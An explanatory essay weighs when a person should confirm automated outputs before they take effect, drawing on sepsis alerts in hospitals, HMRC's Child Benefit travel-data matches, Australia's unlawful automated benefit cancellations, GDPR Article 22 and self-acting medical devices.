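# Human confirmation before automated alerts and decisions take effect: hospitals and public administration

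## How an automated output takes effect, and where a person can step in

A confirmation rule requires a person to approve an automated output before it takes effect. An automated output is anything a rule-based program or a trained model produces about a person, such as an alert that a patient may be getting worse, a risk score, a match between two databases, or a decision to stop a benefit. Its effect is the first change it makes for that person, such as the start of a treatment or the loss of a payment.

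Hospitals and public bodies both rely on automated outputs and must decide at which point a person should intervene. Delay can kill a patient whose infection is spreading. Stopping a benefit a week late costs the state one week's payment, while stopping it wrongly can leave a family without income. People who argue about confirmation rules often have different steps in mind, so it helps to follow one alert and one benefit decision from the record to the person affected.

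### From a vital sign to an antibiotic

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and patients need antibiotics and fluids early. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a trial of a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The source record, the data from which the program computes its output, is the patient's electronic chart. The wards record blood pressure and breathing rate every four hours and level of consciousness every twelve. The program gives one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, one for 22 or more breaths a minute, and one for a score below the maximum of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness. When a patient reaches two points within twelve hours, the program issues a "possible sepsis alert".

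People have already shaped this process by setting the threshold at two points and deciding how often to measure. A patient who worsens just after a round may wait hours before the program has new measurements to score.

A trained model can replace the point score. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 clinicians who worked with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a model that learned patterns of sepsis risk from five years of hospital data. Its developers also had to choose a threshold. After clinicians asked for something they could verify at the bedside, the developers held the alert back until the chart showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

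The Saudi program only notifies staff. The alert appears on the bedside nurse's worklist with a request to tell the medical team, the charge nurse's mobile device sounds, and the doctor sees a pop-up when opening the patient's file. No one has to approve these notifications. On wards where the trial has not yet introduced the alerts, the program still computes them but shows them to no one, so they have no effect.

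People often use "acting on an alert" to cover four different effects. The mildest is showing the alert to a nurse, and another is calling a team. Many hospitals have a rapid response team that comes to ward patients who are deteriorating, and the hospital has to decide whether a nurse may call it because of an alert or must find a doctor first. Arabi and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of a programme that trained staff to recognise sepsis and let nurses call the team themselves. The median time from a positive score to the call fell from 11.8 hours to 1.7. Because the programme introduced the training and the permission together, the study can't show which of them reduced the delay.

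A protocol of tests, such as blood cultures, and treatment follow the call. Hospitals have people check alerts before these steps in different ways. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a system for children in which the nurse receives the alert and informs the physician. The physician reviews the records, marks sepsis as confirmed or ruled out, and then orders the "Golden Hour" set if the patient needs it. The University of Michigan's children's hospital made its first alert deliberately sensitive and follows it with a second screen and a bedside huddle, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. With TREWS, a physician or other prescriber can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it, and only prescribers can place orders.

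A hospital can send a sepsis alert before anyone confirms it but require a person to confirm the antibiotic before it is given, as these hospitals do. Whether a person should confirm first therefore depends on the effect in question. The alert's effect on patients also needs to be separated from that of other measures introduced with it. The programme in *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* began with an alert, a ready-made set of sepsis orders, staff education and weekly text messages to doctors, and it also included a sepsis response team. If patients did better under such a programme, the alert may have had little to do with it.

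### From a passenger list to a stopped payment

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Payments may stop if a claimant spends more than eight weeks outside the UK, and claimants must report such absences themselves, according to the government's announcement *Child benefit action to save 350 million from claimants abroad*. Some never do, so HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least twelve weeks. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, covers the scheme's 2024 pilot and two rollouts.

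The match is the automated output. HMRC can then respond in several ways, some much more serious for the claimant than others. It can select the case for an enquiry, which by itself takes nothing away. It can suspend the payment, which at 2026-27 rates is £44.95 a week for a family with two children. It can end the entitlement, and the claimant then has to get that decision overturned. It can also calculate an overpayment and demand back money that the family has probably spent.

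In the first rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC opened the enquiry and suspended the payment in one step, then wrote to ask for proof of residence. By October it had done this to 23,794 claimants. Anyone who sent nothing within a month risked losing their entitlement.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and ended eligibility. In the pilot, experienced staff had first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, and had dropped 12% of matches on that ground. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The staff who suspended payments then had little to check the travel match against except a short list of exclusions, such as claimants who had died or who already faced another enquiry.

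Officials had even less involvement in decisions under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss duties such as appointments and job searches. Each missed duty earns a demerit point. After five points and an assessment, the next failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third cancels the payment, with a four-week wait before the job seeker can claim again. Until 2022 the law obliged officials to impose the penalty on anyone who had persistently failed to meet their duties without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion and required them to consider the person's circumstances first, but nobody changed the software to match.

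The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost their income support automatically, and that the cancellations were unlawful. Officers had decided whether each job seeker broke the rule, but nobody decided whether the job seeker should lose the money. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* quotes the finding that officers "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration", and the payment stopped as soon as they recorded a failure.

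### Four arrangements

There are four ways to arrange a person's involvement around the moment an automated output takes effect, and HMRC has tried something close to each of them on the same benefit.

- Confirm first: the output has no effect until a person approves it. In the pilot, staff ran the payroll check before they suspended anyone's payment.
- Act unless someone objects within a set time: the output takes effect when a deadline passes without an objection. In the second rollout, from March 2026, claimants have a month to send proof before HMRC suspends the payment, and a further month before it ends the entitlement.
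- Act first with routine review: the output takes effect at once, and a person later checks the cases whether or not anyone has complained. In the autumn of 2025 HMRC went back over the suspended cases with a simpler payroll check and restored 5,327 payments.
- Act first with review only on request: the output takes effect at once, and a person looks again only if someone asks. A claimant whose entitlement HMRC has ended can request a "Mandatory Reconsideration" and, after that, appeal.

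The examples don't fit the definitions neatly. HMRC's review in autumn 2025 was a corrective measure that nobody had planned as a routine step, and even in the pilot, claimants lost their payments before they could reply.

Medical writers often use three terms instead. In *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a graphic from the American Medical Informatics Association, a human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, a human "on the loop" supervises a system that acts on its own and intervenes if needed, and a system with the human "out of the loop" acts without review. These terms are too coarse for a claimant, because "on the loop" could mean that an official checks every suspended payment within days, or that an official will look into it if the family works out whom to ring.

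### When nobody answers

Each arrangement also needs a default for when nobody responds to an output in time. This default can determine the outcome of more cases than people's responses do. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's widely used sepsis model in 2023. The response rate was much higher for TREWS, with clinicians entering an evaluation for 89% of alerts. But a delay of a few hours matters in sepsis, and they entered an evaluation within an hour for only 53% of alerts and within three hours for 73%.

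In the Saudi trial, a doctor who answers "yes, this is sepsis" closes the alert for 24 hours, and one who answers "no" switches it off for 12. Choosing "Remind me later" brings the pop-up back each time a doctor opens the file. If no doctor opens the file, the pop-up never appears, and the response depends on the nurses. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes the Mayo Clinic's intensive care display, where a yellow icon stays up for at least six hours unless staff complete the recommended care or turn it off. A hospital could instead send an unanswered alert to a senior nurse or a rapid response team after a fixed number of minutes.

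A careless response to an alert can be worse than none. In an interview for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), one clinician described dismissing sepsis pop-ups many times just to clear the screen. Under the Saudi settings, a click like that would silence the alert for twelve hours.

None of these hospital designs starts treatment if staff don't respond. In the benefit cases, it is claimants who must respond, and their benefits stop if they don't. In HMRC's first rollout, a month without a reply ended the payment permanently unless the claimant challenged the decision. In the second, it only suspends the payment. Staff handled the cases in both rollouts, but a parent who was in hospital when the letter came is much better off under the second, partly because a missing payment also alerts them to the problem and is harder to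 overlook than a letter.

### Counting right and wrong outputs

How much a person can add by confirming outputs depends on how often the outputs are wrong, which can be counted in several ways. In an example with invented numbers, a program screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

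Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. A false positive is an alert about someone who does not have the condition, and here there are 95. In administration, a false positive is a decision that takes something from a person, or refuses them something, when they have not broken the rule. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

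On wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same program still catches 80% of them (8 patients) and still flags one in ten of the rest (99 patients). The positive predictive value falls to 8 in 107, about 7%. A larger share of the alerts is false because sepsis is rarer on these wards, even though the program is no worse than before.

Henry and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. HMRC also judged 38% of the claimants in its first rollout ineligible, compared with 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot. Both 38% figures depend on who gave the final answer, so they can't simply be read as positive predictive values. The TREWS figure rests on clinicians' opinions at the time, and the HMRC figure rests partly on payments ending by default when claimants did not reply. The National Audit Office sorts the 23,794 HMRC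 cases into ineligible, eligible, removed after the payroll check and still open. It has no separate category for people who never replied, so those whose payments ended by default are presumably counted as ineligible, which would make the match look more accurate than it was. HMRC also let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some who had really left may have been judged eligible, which would have the opposite effect.

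Sensitivity is harder to measure. Researchers could estimate it at 82% for TREWS because they searched hospital records for sepsis cases the model had missed. To measure it for its own system, a benefits agency would have to investigate people the system never flagged.

One can use these counts and the harm done by errors and delays to work out when human confirmation is worth waiting for, but people disagree about how serious the harm is and what the person confirming would actually do. Some think a person must approve an output before it affects anyone. Others think outputs should take effect at once and people should review them afterwards, because waiting also does harm. Still others think a duty to confirm gives false assurance, since people tend to follow an automated output even when other information shows it to be wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. And some would require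 confirmation only for certain effects, so that a nurse sees an alert immediately but nobody loses an entitlement until a person has decided that they should.

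## The view that a person must confirm first

Nurses' unions, welfare advocates, ombudsmen and many data-protection lawyers think an automated output should not affect anyone until a person has approved it. Kate Allingham runs Economic Justice Australia, whose member centres help people with benefit problems. When the Australian government announced in October 2026 that it would bring back some benefit cancellations, she said decisions about payments people survive on need "discretion applied by human beings who take adequate time". *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) includes her words and a joint statement by five groups.

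Nurses who spoke to reporters for Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) mostly welcome properly tested tools. They object when a protocol turns an alert into an order before it reaches them.

Supporters of human confirmation make four claims: automated outputs are often wrong about individuals, a person can weigh facts the program never received, someone must be accountable for the result, and the people affected often cannot contest a mistake.

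### How often outputs are wrong about individuals

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. His hospital requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients they already know are in danger. Scientific American also describes the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried on a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. According to Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, its alerts were vague, and nurses noticed seriously ill patients sooner without it. The hospital decided against the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

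Mitchell's figure is one nurse's impression. Even if it is right, it would be a good result for a sepsis alert, since clinicians confirmed only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. His complaint is also a problem for the confirm-first view, because the duty to check every alert takes up his colleagues' time.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives firmer numbers from Australia, where private employment service providers report most job seekers' missed duties. If a job seeker is already in the framework's last stage, the "Penalty Zone", the software suspends the payment at once, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, then investigates. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the agency investigated 18,170 such reports and rejected 27% of them, about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. A conversation beforehand might have prevented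 those suspensions.

But the reports came from providers' employees, who had already considered whether the job seeker had a valid reason and had got it wrong. So the 27% supports a second check by someone who talks to the person concerned, but it doesn't show that people judge better than software.

### Facts the program never received

The reasons for those rejections support the confirm-first view more than their number does. In 21% of them, a medical condition had kept the job seeker from complying, and in another 21% the job seeker had been confused about the requirement, for example by turning up on the wrong day. Other cases involved a major personal crisis (10%), caring duties or bereavement (9%) or homelessness (5%). Only 7% were cases with no failure to comply. Some of a further 8% were too, but that category combines wrongly reported failures with transport trouble. The record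 was usually correct that the person had missed the appointment, but the software had no information about why.

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, faced the same problem a few years ago while helping in the emergency department. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol prescribed. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that failing kidneys can't clear a large volume of fluid, which may end up in the lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that could raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

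Hart was formally free to use his judgement, and the hospital describes AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff. But the protocol had determined the treatment before he examined the patient, and his objection came across as defiance. To refuse, he had to disobey a senior colleague, knowing that delay is dangerous if a patient has sepsis. He prevailed because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The account is Hart's, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

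The charge nurse had approved the fluids, which would have satisfied a rule that only required a member of staff to confirm. The case therefore supports giving the decision to whoever has examined the patient. It doesn't show that the alert was wrong, since the woman may well have had sepsis. The danger was in responding to the alert with the routine fluids.

Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, followed an alert she disagreed with. An algorithm had flagged her patient for sepsis, and she was sure it had failed to account for his leukaemia. She believed that hospital rules obliged her to follow the protocol, that only a doctor could approve an exception, and that she might face discipline if she was wrong. She drew blood, at some risk of infection to the patient, and the test came back negative. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the hospital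 replied that its protocol is only a recommendation and that it doesn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care.

Both sides may be telling the truth. A nurse who thinks she can't refuse will act the same way as one who can't. A negative result also doesn't prove that the test was a mistake, since leukaemia leaves patients prone to infection.

National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they couldn't override it at all. The union has a stake in the results, but they suggest that many nurses see their position as Beebe saw hers.

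A hospital could respond to Hart's case by changing the software so that it checks for kidney failure before anyone starts fluids. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the software will always lack some information, such as how patients answer questions or how they walk. His argument is persuasive at a bedside but less so in an office, where an official may have no more information than the software.

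The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed Services Australia's interviews, where the providers' notes on job seekers appeared minimal and generic. The result depended mostly on how well people could explain private troubles to an official they had never dealt with. From July to September 2024, the agency carried out 3,820 assessments of whether job seekers could do what their job plans required, and in 51% it found that they couldn't. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was information that the job seeker had only just disclosed. An official who confirmed outputs from the file alone would probably have missed it, so someone has to ask for the facts that the program lacks if confirmation is to bring them in.

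### Someone to answer for the decision

A person who loses a benefit should be able to find out who decided it and why. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework nobody had decided. The 2022 amendment had created the officials' discretion by saying that they "may", and no longer "must", cancel a payment. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the unchanged software made 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. (The figure of 9,642 people in one trade report is probably 964 with the Ombudsman's footnote number, 2, stuck on the end.)

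The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the error to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy. DEWR's policy staff thought that the new wording supported existing practice and that the department's lawyers knew how much of that practice was automatic. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the wording would do. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important", but it raised no further concerns after DEWR replied that processes would stay the same.

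Both agencies had quality checks, but these missed the error because everyone assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a cancelled payment looked like a correct result. DEWR tested new software releases against its business rules but could not satisfy the Ombudsman that anyone had tested the software against the law. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that legislation did not support and a team that investigated serious harm to customers.

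External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning.

An official who had to write down why cancellation was appropriate would probably have noticed the new discretion on the first case. That is a good argument for confirmation. But officials were already judging the excuse, and a loosely worded rule might have counted that as confirmation, so the rule would have to require them to approve the cancellation itself.

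Someone can also be answerable for a decision that no official has confirmed. Australian social security law treats a decision by an authorised computer program as the decision of DEWR's secretary. A senior public servant was therefore answerable for all 985 cancellations, although nobody had considered whether they were appropriate. Making a junior official confirm each one might only shift the blame to that official, a worry Ben Green raises in his critique of human oversight. Supporters of confirmation can reply that the secretary's formal responsibility did not help job seekers until outside lawyers happened to notice the problem.

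### People who are badly placed to object

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state cut off welfare, partly because people without income can hardly fight a case. The people who lost their payments in Australia were often in that position. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 24% of them had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, and 46% were First Nations people, compared with 16% of the people using the same employment services.

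These job seekers could not appeal the demerit points or the assessment that put them in the Penalty Zone. They could challenge the cancellation, but Services Australia's standard letter gave no detailed reasons and mentioned the right of review in small print at the end. In one of four recorded interviews that the Ombudsman viewed, the official did not mention this right. The Antipoverty Centre and its partners say that callers to the department's helpline routinely wait more than three hours.

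Emergency patients are usually even less able to object. The woman in Nevada had dangerously low blood pressure and could not be expected to argue about fluids, so someone else had to object for her.

Someone could accept all this and still think confirmation is the wrong remedy. Clear letters, a helpline that staff answer promptly and payments that continue during an appeal would all make it easier to object to mistakes, including those made by people. The Ombudsman itself recommended a change of this kind for suspensions, saying that job seekers in the Penalty Zone should ideally have five days to give a reason before their payment stops, as those in the earlier stages already do. The payment would still stop if they did not respond, so the change would do little for someone who was seriously ill or never received the message.

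A right to compensation didn't provide a quick remedy either. DEWR reviewed each unlawful cancellation and set out to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, about A$1,445 each. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid penalties because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter didn't say when the cancellation had happened. The Ombudsman judged the scheme unfair because people had to find records, in some cases from three years earlier, to correct the government's mistake.

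Those 651 cases may be the best evidence for human confirmation in the affair. The department itself estimated that officials who considered the circumstances would have spared about two-thirds of the people who lost their payments. But the reviewers had hindsight and critics were watching them, so they may have been more generous than a busy official would have been at the time.

DEWR has since accepted much of the argument. *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) commits the department to having human decision-makers consider a job seeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and any family violence, before they reduce or cancel a payment for a missed duty. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said penalties for persistent failures would stay paused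 until the necessary safeguards were in place, probably in the first quarter of 2027.

According to DEWR, two other penalties returned on 26 October 2026: cancellation for people who don't reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspension for refusing work. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says the returning penalties allow cancellation "without human oversight". Duggan had promised IT changes, better guidance and additional safeguards for these two, but his section on human decision-making deals with the penalties that remain paused, so his statement leaves unclear whether a person now decides each of these cancellations.

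The number of people affected may be much larger than 964. Economic Justice Australia estimates that illegal cancellations affected roughly 310,000 people, though this figure must include other kinds of cancellation. In October 2026 DEWR began inviting more people to claim compensation. Its Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament ordered in 2022, was still a draft. The five advocacy groups don't think human confirmation would be enough, and they want the government to scrap the compliance framework.

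### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Data-protection lawyers usually start from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping a benefit plainly does.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. That intervention can come after the decision has taken effect. Human involvement is therefore the default, but a government can pass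 a law that lets a benefits agency act before anyone reviews the decision.

Organisations can also try to stay outside Article 22 by pointing to a human at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, computes scores that predict whether people will pay what they owe. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no effective way to get an explanation, because the bank didn't have the details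 of the calculation and SCHUFA would not have had to give them.

The same reasoning could apply to a public body whose staff approve nearly every match that a program returns. The test is how much the program's output influences the decision in practice, regardless of who signs it.

Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities issued in 2018, human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, considers all the relevant data, and does more than a token review. It is doubtful that HMRC's temporary staff met that standard, because they had little to check a travel match against before they suspended a payment. Hart had the competence and had seen the catheter, but he lacked the authority to change the treatment.

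Britain has moved away from confirmation as the default, and now allows organisations to act on many automated decisions first and have a person look at the case only on request. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Act permits most such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

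## The view that outputs should act at once and be reviewed afterwards

Ministers responsible for large benefit systems, several legal scholars and the engineers who design implanted heart devices think that some or most automated outputs should take effect at once and that people should review them afterwards. They accept that outputs are sometimes wrong, but argue that waiting for a person to confirm them also harms people, and that the person may be wrong too.

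### What it costs to wait

Each winter, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development helps pensioners and people on benefits with heating costs, using software to grant the payment automatically. The ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* estimates that granting it by hand would occupy about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. More than 900,000 people received the payment in June 2022, so each of them would have to process about 37 cases a day, at roughly 13 minutes each. The payment runs for 22 weeks from 1 May. If staff started work that day, the last people in the queue would go without it for more than a third of the season.

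The ministry wanted the power to automate more decisions, and it chose an example that favoured its case. People qualify for the payment because they already receive a benefit or pension, so an official would have little to add, and the decision gives them money. Social Security Scotland limits automation to decisions of that kind, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. Its software can award the Scottish Child Payment, but staff handle the case of anyone the software finds doesn't meet the criteria.

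Delay can also hurt people when the decision goes against them. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children that receives Child Benefit for a year after its entitlement ends will owe HMRC about £2,337. If an official takes months to confirm a correct match with travel records, that debt grows.

People are also inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared American immigration judges in the same city who heard asylum claims by applicants from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. A rule-based program always gives the same answer for the same file. But consistency is an advantage only if the answer is right, and the Australian software that unlawfully cancelled 985 payments was also consistent.

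Supporters also hope to free staff for harder cases. The New Zealand ministry estimated that automating one task, counting child support as income for about 50,800 families a year, would save it from hiring about 150 people. It wants staff to spend more time talking to claimants about work. The time saved will help with harder cases only if the ministry keeps its staff. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that Ingrid Leary, an opposition Labour MP, told Parliament the government was using automation to replace staff who could lose their jobs after the Budget.

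### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote the best-known legal defence of this view, *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four principles that might entitle people to have a human decide their case and finds that none supports a general right.

One justification Huq considers for a general right to a human decision is accuracy. People also make mistakes and discriminate, so this argument requires evidence that they do so less often than the machine, which will vary from task to task. Another is people's interest in taking part and being given reasons. But an official can refuse an application without ever meeting the applicant, and an agency that uses a program can still invite evidence first. A third is the complaint that machines judge individuals by what is true of similar people, but officials also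 do this when they rely on rules of thumb. The last is harm to people other than the one whose case is being decided, and Huq doesn't think this justifies a general right either.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes a broader right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Some scholars go further and would require institutions to automate certain high-stakes decisions once a machine outperforms people.

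In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if the risks it gives match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk of sepsis should turn out to have it. Huq means more than this by calibration, since he thinks the right could also address most concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

His approach changes what review is for. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* defends the same right but points out that individual appeals can increase the number of errors. Suppose that mostly wealthy parents challenge low school grades, and that officials mistakenly raise some of these grades even though all of them were correct. The grades would then be less accurate overall than if nobody had appealed. The essay concludes that review should examine the tool's overall performance as well as single cases.

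One good reply is that calibration in the statistical sense guarantees very little by itself. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a program that gives every patient a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't help staff tell which patients have it. Another concerns fairness between groups. If a condition is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect program can't be equally well calibrated for both and also produce the same rates of false positives and missed cases in both. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and a right to calibration doesn't settle that.

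Many benefit decisions don't involve a prediction. Testing calibration would not have revealed the problem with the Australian cancellations, because the software applied its rule as designed and the mistake was a legal one.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, answer the claim that people's failings justify handing decisions to machines. They argue that automation favours facts that are easy to count and leaves out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. The illness or bereavement that made the Australian job seekers miss appointments is an example of what can be left out. But they also think people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument gives little support for having an official approve each one.

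A claimant would also struggle to enforce Huq's right. Even the National Audit Office's figures leave the accuracy of HMRC's travel matches unclear, and a parent who has lost Child Benefit has far less access to the data than the auditors had.

Huq makes a strong case against a right to a human decision in every case, but his argument is weaker against a right limited to decisions that depend on facts only the person affected can supply. Someone needs to ask that person what happened, even when the average error rate is low.

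### Devices that treat without asking

Some medical devices already treat patients without waiting for anyone's approval. The clearest example is the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, which doctors give to people at high risk of ventricular fibrillation. In this condition, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and stop moving blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for every minute without a shock.

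In the most common design, a wire inside the heart picks up the electrical signal of each beat, and the device measures the gaps between beats. Under one typical setting, it treats the rhythm as dangerous once 30 of the last 40 gaps are shorter than 320 milliseconds, a heart rate above about 188 beats a minute. It can also compare the timing of the upper and lower chambers, or the shape of the signal with that of a normal beat, which helps it recognise fast rhythms that begin in the upper chambers and usually don't need a shock. For some dangerous rhythms, it first tries a short burst of rapid pacing. If that fails, it charges for several seconds, checks that the rhythm has continued, and delivers the shock.

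The device can still misread a fast but harmless rhythm, or electrical noise from a damaged wire, and give a conscious patient a painful shock. In the PRAETORIAN trial (Knops et al., 2020), about 7% of patients with a wire inside the heart had at least one inappropriate shock over four years, compared with about 10% of patients whose device and wire sat under the skin.

Doctors have reduced such errors by making defibrillators slower to act. Moss and colleagues compared three ways of programming the devices in the MADIT-RIT trial of 1,500 patients, published in 2012. Under the conventional settings, devices began treating rhythms from 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds, and 20% of patients received inappropriate pacing or shocks over an average of 1.4 years. The share was about 5% when devices ignored rhythms below 200 beats a minute, and also when they waited longer before treating, up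 to a minute for the slower rhythms. Deaths were about half as common with the higher threshold and did not increase with the longer wait. Many fast rhythms stop without treatment, so a short pause prevented some errors that a person's check might prevent elsewhere.

Automated insulin delivery is less urgent and needs more judgement. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, but too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures or death. In one widely used system, Control-IQ, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes and a program forecasts the level half an hour ahead. If the forecast is below 70 mg/dL, the pump suspends insulin. If it is above 160, the pump increases the background supply, and above 180 it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. The correction is only 60% of the full dose the program calculates, which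 limits the harm if the forecast is wrong. The user still has to enter meals.

Brown and colleagues (2019) tested this system in a six-month trial of 168 people. Users of the automated system spent about 13 fewer minutes a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL than a control group that used a pump and a sensor, and nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

Karges and colleagues published less reassuring results in 2025 from a registry of nearly 14,000 young people, mostly in Germany. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred about 5.6 times per 100 patient-years with automated delivery and 6.6 times without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, was more common with automated delivery, at about 1.7 cases per 100 patient-years compared with 1.0. Patients and their doctors had chosen the treatment, so other differences between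 the groups may explain part of this increase. The results still suggest that users need to know what to do when the pump or its tubing fails.

It is reasonable for a defibrillator to act alone because seconds matter, the device measures the electrical fault it treats, and it delivers a narrow set of treatments tested in trials. The insulin pump has more time, but its sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags a few minutes behind the blood. The pump compensates by giving small doses that it can adjust every few minutes. In both cases, a doctor sets limits and the patient agrees to the device beforehand, when there is time for human judgement.

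A sepsis alert shares few of these features. Treatment is urgent, but clinicians usually have minutes or hours to examine the patient. No single measurement identifies sepsis, so programs infer it from signs that many other illnesses also cause, sometimes using readings that are hours old. Antibiotics and large volumes of fluid are also much broader treatments than a shock, as the case of Adam Hart's patient with failing kidneys shows.

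Alerts from continuous monitors are more like defibrillators, because the monitor measures a falling oxygen level directly. But the reading may be falling because of pneumonia, a blood clot or a probe that has slipped off a finger, and each calls for a different response. The comparison therefore supports showing the alert at once, or even sending it straight to a response team, as some hospitals do, but not starting treatment automatically.

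### Britain's 2025 Act

Public bodies seldom face emergencies that require action within seconds, so supporters of acting first point to the volume of decisions and the chance to correct mistakes later. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes this approach. It became law on 19 June 2025, and its main data-protection changes came into force on 5 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes the new approach to automated decisions as permission with safeguards.

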